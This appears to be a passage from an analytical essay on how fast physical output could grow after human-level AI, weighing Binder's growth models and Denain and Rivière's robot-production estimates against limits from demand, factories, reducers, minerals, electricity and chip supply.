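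Even a correct calculation would apply only to an economy that had already automated its work and shifted towards machinery and metals. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on a forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. This is fair, and Binder partly concedes it. In Part 1 he writes that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but that this is a claim about technology, not economics. The maximum growth rate depends on conditions such as full automation, and most of the uncertainty is about whether those conditions will hold.

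### Who would buy the output?

Factories could double every year without a matching rise in household demand, because in an economy growing at its maximum rate, businesses buy almost everything. Steelworks sell to machinery plants, which sell to builders and power companies, which in turn supply steelworks. Each purchase makes sense as long as the buyer expects the new capacity to be useful.

Industrial growth ultimately depends on demand for something other than more factories, and consumers alone could provide that demand for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, or at least five and a half years at 20 months each. He expects cheap production to create further demand, such as for custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal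 care.

Whether people could afford these things is a separate problem. If wages collapsed and only a few people owned the machines, demand would come from the owners, from governments or from people who received a share of the profits. That demand might be for weapons or private projects instead of homes. An arms race could use far more steel than consumers would, because each side's needs grow with the other's arsenal.

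Weak demand could therefore end an industrial explosion, most likely after several doublings. Ten doublings would multiply output about a thousandfold, and ordinary consumption seems unlikely to require that much steel and concrete. Growth would then continue only if the people who controlled industry had a very large project in mind.

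## How would the build-out from today's economy proceed?

Yearly doubling applies to an economy that has already automated its work and makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Today's economy has few capable robots and makes mostly consumer goods and services. If human-level AI arrived tomorrow, firms could soon use it in every office, but people would still do nearly all the manual work, including building the first large wave of robots. The build-out would therefore start with human workers taking instructions from AI.

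### What could people achieve under AI direction?

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a tenfold gain by multiplying factors of 2 for workers, 3 for firms and 2 for additional manual labour, then rounding down from 12.

The factor of 2 for workers rests partly on pay. Labourers in the United States earn $13 to $26 an hour, so the best-paid earn twice as much as the worst-paid. But AI would have to raise the output of the average worker, not just the worst. If the average wage is about $19.50, the best-paid earn only a third more, partly because of where they live and which industry employs them. Davidson and Hadshar also cite better evidence from studies within single firms, where the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Colleagues often use similar equipment, so more of this gap probably comes from the workers themselves.

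AI could close the part of the gap that comes from knowledge. Through a headset, it could tell an electrician which cable to run first and catch a wiring mistake before anyone plasters the wall. It couldn't give workers stamina or manual skill. On an assembly line, a faster fitter doesn't raise output unless the slowest station speeds up too. Davidson and Hadshar also allow that AI could make people more productive than today's best workers, which seems most plausible where crews spend much of the day waiting for materials or each other.

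The factor of 3 for firms compares top firms with the average firm. Top firms presumably attract better workers, so multiplying by both 2 and 3 counts part of the gain twice. AI could give every workshop a first-rate manager, which would help with scheduling, stock control and quality. But a badly laid out plant with worn presses would stay that way until its owner paid to rebuild it.

The last factor of 2 is a judgement. Doubling the manual workforce would require as many new manual workers as there are now. AI would free office workers by making their old jobs worthless, but many would be too old, unwell or unwilling to switch. The new workers would also need tools, vehicles and places to work. In the standard growth model with a capital share of 0.4, doubling labour while machinery stays fixed raises output by only 52% (2^0.6 = 1.52). Running plants at night would ease this limit by using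 existing machines for more hours.

Suppose that AI achieves only half of each gain. Workers become 1.5 times as productive, firms become twice as productive, and the manual workforce grows by half, so output rises 4.5-fold. If the extra labour has to share today's machinery, output rises only a little more than threefold. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the tenfold estimate shrinks under less generous assumptions. A threefold rise would still equal about 37 years of growth at 3%.

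In principle, firms could quickly start using AI to direct human workers, who might need only a phone with a camera. Davidson and Hadshar expect regulation and people's ability to adapt to affect the pace. A build-out depends most on trades such as construction, machining and electrical work, so AI would speed it up even if it made only those workers more productive.

### How many robots do factories make now?

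Denain and Rivière studied how fast people could scale up robot production. They assume ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers do the work. They largely leave out the effect of robots helping build robots, which they expect to matter only once many robots are in use. The table gives their estimates for 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
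| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production has grown the fastest, but its trend is the least informative, because doubling production from a few hundred machines is easy and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, not for productive work. If the trend continued to 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids a year, a projection that Denain and Rivière call speculative. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because customers already use them for inspection, security and surveillance.

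Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. The number in use grew 9% to 5 million. At that rate, it would double in about eight years.

China's robot stock has grown much faster, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). In 2025, China installed 354,000 more, 59% of installations worldwide, while installations in the European Union fell 11%, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga*.

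The industry expects annual installations of these machines to grow by only about 7% a year, which would double them in ten years. Income Magazine's *Cinci milioane de roboți funcționează în prezent în fabricile din întreaga lume* gives the federation's forecast of 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Robots that work outside the factory floor are growing faster. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) puts shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%, and nearly half of them move goods.

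The federation also counted humanoids for the first time. DCNews reports that it counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made more than twice as many. Both figures could be right, since the federation's count leaves out other uses. Many of the 7,000 went to firms that wanted to record training data for AI, and carmakers testing humanoids typically have fewer than ten each.

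But production is still growing quickly. The estimate of 22,500 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 is consistent with output doubling every six months, provided this estimate and the one for 2025 include the same things. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

### What happened when demand jumped in the past?

If robots became able to do most manual work, demand for them would jump. Denain and Rivière look for precedents, mostly in wartime. The table shows how many times larger output became each year before and after demand jumped.

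| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Camera-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

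Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a jump in demand raises the yearly growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This would shorten the doubling time to 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for established types. Robotic arms are an exception, because they start from such slow growth that the lower factor gives a doubling time of about 20 months.

They then imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of faster growth would bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year. Reaching the top of that range would require output to grow more than fivefold every year, faster than any case in the table. Todd's suggestion that converted car factories might make a billion humanoids a year within five years would require even faster growth, about ninefold every year from the 2025 level.

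The build-out could also be faster than the precedents suggest. A machine that replaces manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than a tank, so manufacturers could raise much more money. But wartime governments could order carmakers to build tanks, a power that robot firms don't have.

### Factories and gears

Before output can rise much, someone has to build more factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière expect that, with unlimited money, building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China, where ten to twelve is usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting an existing plant is quicker than building a new one. For example, Ford needed eight to ten months to switch its Louisville plant to electric cars.

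Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space needed to make humanoids on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the manufacturer Agility. It makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but Agility is aiming for 10,000. They assume the plant could reach 60% of that target, in which case making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The assumed output per square foot is close to that of car factories, so it seems reasonable for a mature plant. RoboFab is still far below that level, and at 500 humanoids a year per plant of its size, making 10 million would take 1.4 billion square feet.

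Finding enough workers looks easier. Twenty such factories would need about 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. Scaling up from RoboFab's planned staff of 500 would put the number needed to run them at nearly 800,000, but Denain and Rivière expect large plants to need fewer people per robot. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so recruits could train while the factories were being built.

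Parts are a tighter limit. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful, but reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, are not. The simple humanoid that Denain and Rivière consider needs six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any.

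This ceiling is about 30 times current production, so reducers don't limit humanoid production today. Reducer makers would probably also expand before reaching it. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand. With such a jump, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids.

Other parts would then run short too. Factories now make enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Making 10 million would take eight times as many, though Denain and Rivière think their figures probably understate current supply. Some designs may not be able to use existing parts at all. Elon Musk says almost every component of Tesla's Optimus is new and has no supply chain yet.

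The next table gives the production rates that Denain and Rivière think the world could reach by the end of 2030, three years after the jump in demand.

| Robots made per year | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | more than 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

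The estimates for humanoid robots are lower than the wartime precedents suggest because firms would spend much of 2028 building factories. Drone production can increase sooner, since Ukrainian workshops have shown that people can make drones without purpose-built plants. All these estimates leave out AI managers and robot builders, either of which could speed up production after the first few waves.

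### Why can't the whole economy switch at once?

Robot production can grow quickly because it starts out small. The rest of industry would also have to expand, and Binder has modelled how long that would take. In a simple version, investors put a fixed fraction f of today's yearly output into a new, fully automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at its maximum growth rate, g. If capital is worth k years of output, the new sector becomes as large as the whole existing economy after

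t = ln(1 + gk/f) / g

years, at which point total output has doubled. Binder takes 13% as a rough upper limit for f, because that is the share of GDP that goes into private structures, equipment and housing in the United States. Doubling then takes about five years. With an f of only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth adds only seven years because the sector's own growth soon dwarfs the money coming in from outside. If g is 0.6, halving f delays the doubling by at most 14 months.

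However, the formula assumes that investors can immediately turn money into machine tools, and the American economy makes few of them. To reach the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery production would have to go through about four more doublings than total output, and construction about two more. Until then, extra money would mostly raise the price of the available machines.

Binder's detailed model includes these limits. It divides the US economy into 71 industries, each with its own installed capital. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of its capacity each industry uses and how much new capital each one gets. No industry can produce more than its capital allows. Goods can go into new capital only after covering other industries' inputs, repairs and consumption. Household consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels. Within these limits, the planner steers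 towards the mix of industries that grows fastest.

Machinery would be the first to grow rapidly, much as the two-good economy grew fastest while it had a stockpile of materials. Today's economy has something like a stockpile, because the planner can redirect steel and labour from new houses and shops to the small machinery industry. In Binder's results, machinery and basic metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer.

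Electricity production grows more slowly because every industry already uses electricity, so the power sector starts out large and has little spare output to redirect. New power stations also need a lot of capital relative to their output. Binder therefore uses the output of utilities, the sector that includes electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years that output takes to grow if new capital starts working immediately.

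| | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current use of equipment | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at Binder's prices, current use | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Same prices, equipment running day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With equipment running day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached the right mix of industries, and electricity doubles almost as fast as the maximum growth rate allows. At Binder's prices, robots and computing again make little difference.

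Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain in physical output from AI-directed workers would take close to ten times the energy, unless AI also found large savings. In Binder's model, even a fully automated economy needs about five to eight years to produce eight times as much electricity. Better-managed workers might quickly raise output by a smaller factor, but the full tenfold increase would have to wait until enough power stations were built.

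Cheap electricity would not remove every limit on growth. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate from 1.15 a year to only about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

### The effect of lags and saving

When equipment runs day and night, waiting for new plants to open lengthens the first doubling of electricity output from 2.4 years to about 4, based on Binder's construction lags, which average 0.3 to 0.5 years. The next table shows the years until electricity output doubles with both these lags and limits on how much output the economy reinvests.

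| Largest share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate modelled | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible. With half of output reinvested and a half-year lag, electricity doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

The saving rate matters little at first. Without lags, capping saving at half of output delays the first doubling by only 0.2 years, because the early economy has too few machine-makers and builders to use much more investment. Saving more than about 70% brings no extra speed. The cap matters more as those industries grow, and it lengthens the second doubling from 1.4 years to 1.9. In an economy that already has the right mix of industries, reinvesting half instead of everything cuts the growth rate nearly in half.

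Without lags, the first doubling takes less than six years even if 80% of output goes to consumption. At the other extreme, an economy that held consumption at today's level would reinvest more than 60% of its output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts any real country would accept this for long.

In the model, consumption can't rise from the first day because some industries already sell everything they can spare to consumers. These industries need about a year to add capacity before consumers and investors can both have more. Economies that reinvest 60–80% of their output overtake those that save less in consumption within a few years.

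### Could the economy reuse what it already owns?

Americans own about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. Davidson and Hadshar expect firms to move existing capital into robot production, which would speed up the early stages. Binder tested this by letting the planner demolish capital in one industry and recover part of its value for use in another. Even when the planner recovered an unrealistically large share, electricity output doubled at most a few months earlier.

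One reason is that people are using most of the existing capital, and the planner can't close hospitals and shops without reducing living standards. Another is that much of the surplus is housing, which can't be used to build factories. Postponing purchases of cars and appliances would also free up little, because durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

Car factories have switched to making tanks or electric vehicles, and some could switch to robots too. A car plant already has the floor space, cranes and power supply that a robot plant needs, so conversion could get the first robots built sooner. But robot factories are a small part of the build-out. The slowest part is adding power stations, and nobody can convert car plants or houses into those.

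### How optimistic is the transition model?

Real investors would make mistakes that a planner who knew every industry's needs in advance would avoid, such as building a steelworks too early or a power station in the wrong place. Some would also wait to see whether the robots worked before spending much. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work from the start, but acknowledges that early builders would still be learning how to automate construction.

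Because the model uses broad industry groups, its planner can also switch a lawnmower factory to making turbine blades immediately. If power stations had to wait years for turbines or transformers, electricity could take longer to double than any figure in the table.

Some assumptions make the modelled build-out too slow. Firms would probably have expanded robot and machinery production before AI could do everything, so the economy might start with more of the industries it needs than it has now. The United States is also a less favourable starting point if countries that already make more machinery, such as China, are closer to the fastest-growing mix of industries. Binder's model also holds trade flows fixed, so American investors can't order more machine tools from abroad, although in reality other countries would be trying to buy the same tools.

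### Higher prices and more factory jobs at first

Binder argues that automation might at first make goods more expensive and increase demand for factory workers, contrary to what people often expect. Once investors believed that AI could run factories, they would compete for the machinery, materials and builders needed for robot factories, data centres and power stations. That would leave fewer builders for flats and less steel for cars, so consumers would pay more for physical goods.

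Higher prices would make it profitable to run idle factories and add shifts. With few robots available, the extra workers would have to be people. They might include former office workers, whom AI could train and direct on the job. Binder thinks factory employment could plausibly rise while the boom lasted.

Pay is harder to predict. Demand for electricians and machinists would raise their wages, but people who had lost office jobs would look for new work and push wages down, especially in jobs that are quick to learn. Higher prices would also hurt households whose income hadn't risen. These effects would fade as robots became numerous enough to do the work and the new factories began to supply consumers as well as investors.

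### Comparing the two robot forecasts

In Binder's model with equipment running day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. He concludes that this is broadly comparable to the 5 to 15 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider possible under a large jump in demand. But he is comparing the total number of robots in existence with the number produced each year.

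Suppose humanoid production grows by a constant percentage each year, starting from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. If it reaches 3 million a year by the end of 2030, factories will have made about another 3 million humanoids by then. If it reaches 10 million a year, they will have made about 7.5 million. If production then doubles in the fourth year, the totals rise to about 7 million and 22 million. By this rough estimate, Binder's 20 million is near the top of what Denain and Rivière call plausible.

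The two forecasts also differ in scope. Binder models only the United States, while Denain and Rivière estimate production for the whole world. His robots can have any shape as long as they cost $30,000, whereas the estimate of 7 to 22 million covers only humanoids, and factories would also be making arms and other types. Binder also counts his four years from when AI and robots become able to do all the work, and his robots help build more robots from the beginning. The comparison shows that his robot numbers are not absurd, but it can't confirm them.

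If robots were in short supply, investors would depend on human builders and factory workers for longer during the build-out, and would have more reason to pay for AI that could make those workers more productive. On Binder's generous assumption that each robot replaces about four full-time workers, 22 million robots would do the work of 88 million people, while 7 million would do the work of 28 million.

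## Could energy, minerals or computer chips run short?

Miners dig the best ore first, so a growing economy has to work poorer deposits, drill deeper wells and haul material further. Each tonne then takes more trucks, mills and pumps. How much this slows growth depends on the share of the economy's capital used to produce the scarce input. If an input that accounted for 1% of the capital stock comes to need ten times as much capital per tonne, the economy needs 9% more capital for the same output, and its growth rate falls by about 8%. If the input accounted for 10%, the economy needs almost twice as much capital, and its growth rate nearly halves.

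In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder multiplies the capital needs of each kind of mining and recalculates the maximum growth rate. The starting rate is 0.79 a year. It assumes that equipment runs day and night and that robots and computing cost what he estimates, and it leaves out construction lags and consumption.

| Capital needed per unit mined | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
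|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| All mining, including other minerals | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Oil and gas account for most of the slowdown in growth because extracting them uses far more capital than any other kind of mining. Their effect is roughly what one would expect, given that they tie up a tenth of all capital. Binder expects capital needs to rise two- to threefold for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings, and by about half for iron and similar ores. Together, the increases for these metals would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year.

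This reasoning applies to inputs that become more expensive. An input that nobody can supply fast enough at any price is a bigger problem, even if its share is small, because every essential industry has to grow as fast as the rest.

### Copper

Copper ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so producing a tonne of copper now takes about 200 tonnes of ore. Binder assumes that halving the grade doubles the capital needed for mining. Smelting costs stay the same, because mills concentrate rich and poor ores to the same standard before smelting. His assumption lies between two published estimates of how energy use rises as grades fall. Fizaine and Court, who included smelting, found a gentler rise across 34 metals. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found a steeper rise for mining and milling alone, because poorer ore needs finer grinding.

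Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's buildings and equipment would therefore take about another 800 million tonnes. The totals for the two largest economies in the table are simple multiples of today's 800 million tonnes, and the other figures are Binder's.

| Size of economy | Copper mined to date | Ore grade | Mining capital per tonne |
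|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.6 billion | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4 billion | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 8 billion | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is probably too optimistic. It requires another 7.2 billion tonnes, but geologists estimate only 5 to 6 billion remain, including undiscovered deposits. Binder bases the row on a total of "more than 5,000 million tonnes" and concedes that his extrapolation probably breaks down there. Its ore grade is also below 0.2%, the practical minimum for conventional processing.

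Below a concentration of about 0.1%, metals would have to be extracted in a completely different way. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that copper and other scarce metals occur in two forms. In ore, they form separate mineral grains, which a mill can separate from the crushed rock. In ordinary rock, single metal atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals, so a refinery would have to break down the whole rock chemically. Skinner thought there was little metal at concentrations in between. Extracting metal from ordinary rock instead of ore would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

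Industry would switch to aluminium long before paying that. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times larger. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, so the main requirement is electricity for smelting, at 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Half a tonne replaces a tonne of copper cable, so a copper shortage would raise electricity demand somewhat, by about 7.5 megawatt-hours for each tonne of copper replaced.

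The speed of mining could be a problem even while good ore remains. Mines produce 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and at that rate another 800 million would take 35 years. This exaggerates the difficulty, because a growing industrial economy wouldn't need to double the wiring in everyone's homes. But copper mines would still have to expand many times over.

### Other metals

The growing economy consists largely of steel, so iron matters more than copper, and iron is plentiful. The poorest iron ores in use contain about 30% iron and the best about 65%, so an economy ten times as large would need only about 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne.

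Nickel is scarcer, and very little of it is in rich deposits. Binder puts its multiplier at 2.5 for a fivefold economy and 4 for a tenfold one. Nodules on one part of the Pacific seabed contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, but as of 2025 no company had mined them commercially and international mining rules were unfinished.

Robot makers might struggle to get enough dysprosium, a rare earth that helps the magnets in compact motors withstand heat. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times the mass they wanted. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need seven times as much mining capital per tonne of dysprosium. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these are about a tenth as strong by the usual measure, which would make a robot's joints bulkier.

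A commenter on Part 1 calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The multiplier table doesn't resolve this objection because it groups gold and silver with iron. But most gold goes into jewellery and bullion, so electronics firms could outbid those buyers for a long time before anyone had to process common rock. Silver would be harder to spare because solar cells use it.

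### Oil, gas and coal

Most oil is burned, so unlike copper it cannot be reused. The world has pumped about 1,570 billion barrels so far. Binder estimates that a third of this, around 500 billion, went into making the capital that exists today, for example by powering the machines that built it. An economy four times as large would need three more stocks of capital of that size, which would take another 1,500 billion barrels. That is all the oil thought to remain, so there would be none to fuel ships, lorries and aircraft in the meantime.

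Binder estimates that even one doubling would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, including the fuel burned along the way. That is 19 to 27 years of production at today's 100 million barrels a day. The oil would also get more expensive. New wells in the Middle East can break even at $27 a barrel, but Arctic wells need about $90.

Natural gas would last longer. About 790 trillion cubic metres remain, and an economy five times as large would need around 300 trillion. Another reader pointed out that companies can also turn gas or coal into liquid fuel. Binder replied that his limit on oil applies only to today's production methods and that plenty of substitutes exist.

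Coal is so abundant that supply hardly limits its use, but Binder expects burning it on this scale to be catastrophic for the climate. He doesn't estimate the warming. If emissions grew in proportion to the economy, one eight times today's size with the same mix of fuels would emit eight times as much carbon dioxide each year. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he expects emissions to become a problem long before fossil fuel reserves run out.

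### Running on electricity

Binder also modelled an economy without fossil fuels. He assumed that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because electric motors waste less energy than engines. Total electricity use then rises by 42%. He ran the model with the whole grid powered by one technology at a time. The annual growth rates again exclude construction lags and consumption.

| Source of power | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
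|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 12 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 18 months |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 17 months |

With today's fuels, the economy would double in 11 months, or 14 if oil and gas came to need five times as much capital. Growth is slower with solar and nuclear power because so much has to be built before they produce any energy. In Part 4, Binder calculates how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers need. Solar power takes 1.6 years, while none of the other industries he lists for the electrified economy, from machine tools to steel, takes more than about a month. Solar power therefore can't grow faster than about 0.64 a year, the inverse of its replacement time, even if the rest of the economy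 needed no resources.

Binder's headline growth rates allow too little for poorer ores and the move to renewable power. Binder doubles the capital needed for mining to cover both, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 a year. But the electrified economy in the table grows at only 0.45 to 0.50, whether it uses nuclear power or solar and batteries. With an average construction lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years, the one-industry formula used earlier reduces 0.45 to about 0.4 or slightly less. The economy would then double in 21 or 22 months, compared with 14 months for the headline figure at the same utilisation.

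### Is four hours of storage enough?

One reader objected that four hours of batteries is far too little to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. This is an especially serious problem for this model because its factories run day and night, and they would have to stop four hours after sunset.

We can roughly estimate the effect of more storage from Binder's numbers. The inverse of the growth rate, 1/g, is approximately proportional to the capital the economy needs. At 2030 costs, the first four hours of storage raise 1/g from 1.47 to 2.22 years. If each additional four hours adds the same amount, 12 hours of storage raises it to 3.7 years. Growth would then be 0.27 a year, and the economy would double in about two years and seven months. Longer storage might cost less per hour, because a battery system needs the same power electronics however long it runs. But 12 hours of storage would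 not be enough for a cloudy week.

The battery industry would have to grow a lot. The United States had more than 26 gigawatts of grid batteries in 2025, and forecasts reported by Fortune (2025) put future capacity at 120 to 150 gigawatts. If 150 gigawatts of batteries could run for four hours, they would hold 600 gigawatt-hours. Americans use roughly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so this is little more than an hour's supply for the country.

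A real grid would have other power sources besides solar and batteries. Nuclear plants run at night, though Binder notes that they take a long time to build. Wind often blows after dark, and gas plants could cover the worst weeks without using much gas. Factories could also do some of their most energy-intensive work around midday. The objection therefore makes a yearly doubling less plausible with current technology but doesn't rule out doubling every two or three years.

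### The dispute over chips

Another reader of Part 1 suspected that advanced computer chips would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. The reader thought the outcome would depend on whether enormous spending could make up for the complexity and long lead times of chipmaking, and that the limit might not appear until around the fourth doubling.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips account for little of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. He said such an economy could also make up for long lead times by building more chip factories in advance. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck because his industry groups were broad. In Part 4, he writes more cautiously that chips, robots and other complex machinery could plausibly limit growth more than energy does.

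A small share of capital eases the concern about cost, but not the one about speed. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* explains why more money and intelligence might not speed up production. Making a chip takes thousands of steps that interact in ways engineers don't fully understand, so some of the chips on each wafer (the silicon disc they are made on) come out defective. To find out why, a factory has to process real wafers and measure them. An AI system could analyse the results instantly but would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed.

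This argument is strongest for new generations of chips. Binder's economy only has to copy existing factories, whose engineers have already found most causes of defects. Robots also need many simpler chips for motors and sensors, and another reader thought production of those would be much easier to expand.

The number of advanced chips needed depends on how much computing human-level AI takes. Binder's central estimate is that a server with eight AI chips can direct about 30 robots. The 20 million robots that his model reaches around its fourth year would then need about 5 million chips, or more than 500 million if human-level AI took 100 times as much computing. Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth a great deal, but he expects them to fall quickly.

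Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep the world's cumulative AI computing below 10^36 operations by 2034. That many operations could still run a 1 PFLOP/s system for about 32 trillion years, so this limit wouldn't restrict the number of robots. It matters more if developing human-level AI takes an extraordinary amount of computing. Human-level AI would also relieve the shortage, at least where the skilled work is mostly cognitive.

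### Chip and power supplies in 2026

The best current evidence on how fast chipmaking can expand comes from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML sold 17 of these machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Sales for the whole year are roughly 65, which *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* mistakenly gives as the quarterly figure.

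DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) puts ASML's output at 44 machines in 2025 and about 65 in 2026, and calculates from the company's plans that it would reach about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. After the jump in 2026, the number of machines made each year would grow by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. A model due in early 2027 will also process 13% more wafers an hour than its predecessor.

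ASML's chief executive said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that some customers were interested in ordering for 2029 and even 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML expects its sales of equipment for making memory chips to rise by about 75% in 2026.

These figures support the reader's doubt that spending could quickly expand chipmaking. Customers have plenty of money but still face a queue that lasts years. However, ASML is planning for today's AI boom with human engineers and suppliers, and it is already looking for ways to exceed its 2028 target. If human-level AI made chips far more valuable and took over much of the engineering, output could grow faster than planned.

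Electricity is also in short supply. An opinion article in Scientific American describes American utilities building gas plants for data centres while grid operators resort to emergency procedures. An investor told Fortune that much of the additional power the world needs can come online quickly enough only if it is renewable. Ars Technica's *Global growth in solar "the largest ever observed for any source"* (2026) reports that solar is expanding fast. But a new solar farm or gas plant still needs transformers and usually a grid connection, and Binder's construction lags don't include the time buyers wait for such equipment.

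### Temporary and lasting shortages

Some shortages would only delay the first doubling. At 14 months each, five doublings take just under six years. If waiting for transformers and lithography machines delayed the start by three years, the total would be just under nine years. A lasting limit would slow every doubling. If the supply of advanced chips could never grow faster than 30% a year, and industry always needed them in proportion to its output, five doublings would take 13 years.

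A shortage of power equipment would also be temporary. Transformers consist mostly of steel, copper or aluminium, and insulation, and an economy that was rapidly expanding its machinery industry could build more factories to make them. But the delay could be longer than Binder's transition model suggests. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that electricity output would double in about four years, assuming that every industry keeps its present methods and power companies therefore keep building with today's mix of fuels. Solar power with batteries would need more capital and probably more time.

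Whether chips would be a lasting limit depends partly on software. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Todd expects, the same chips could direct three times as many robots a year later, and 30% more lithography machines would be plenty. Binder's calculation leaves out such progress, without which chipmakers would eventually have to expand as fast as other industries.

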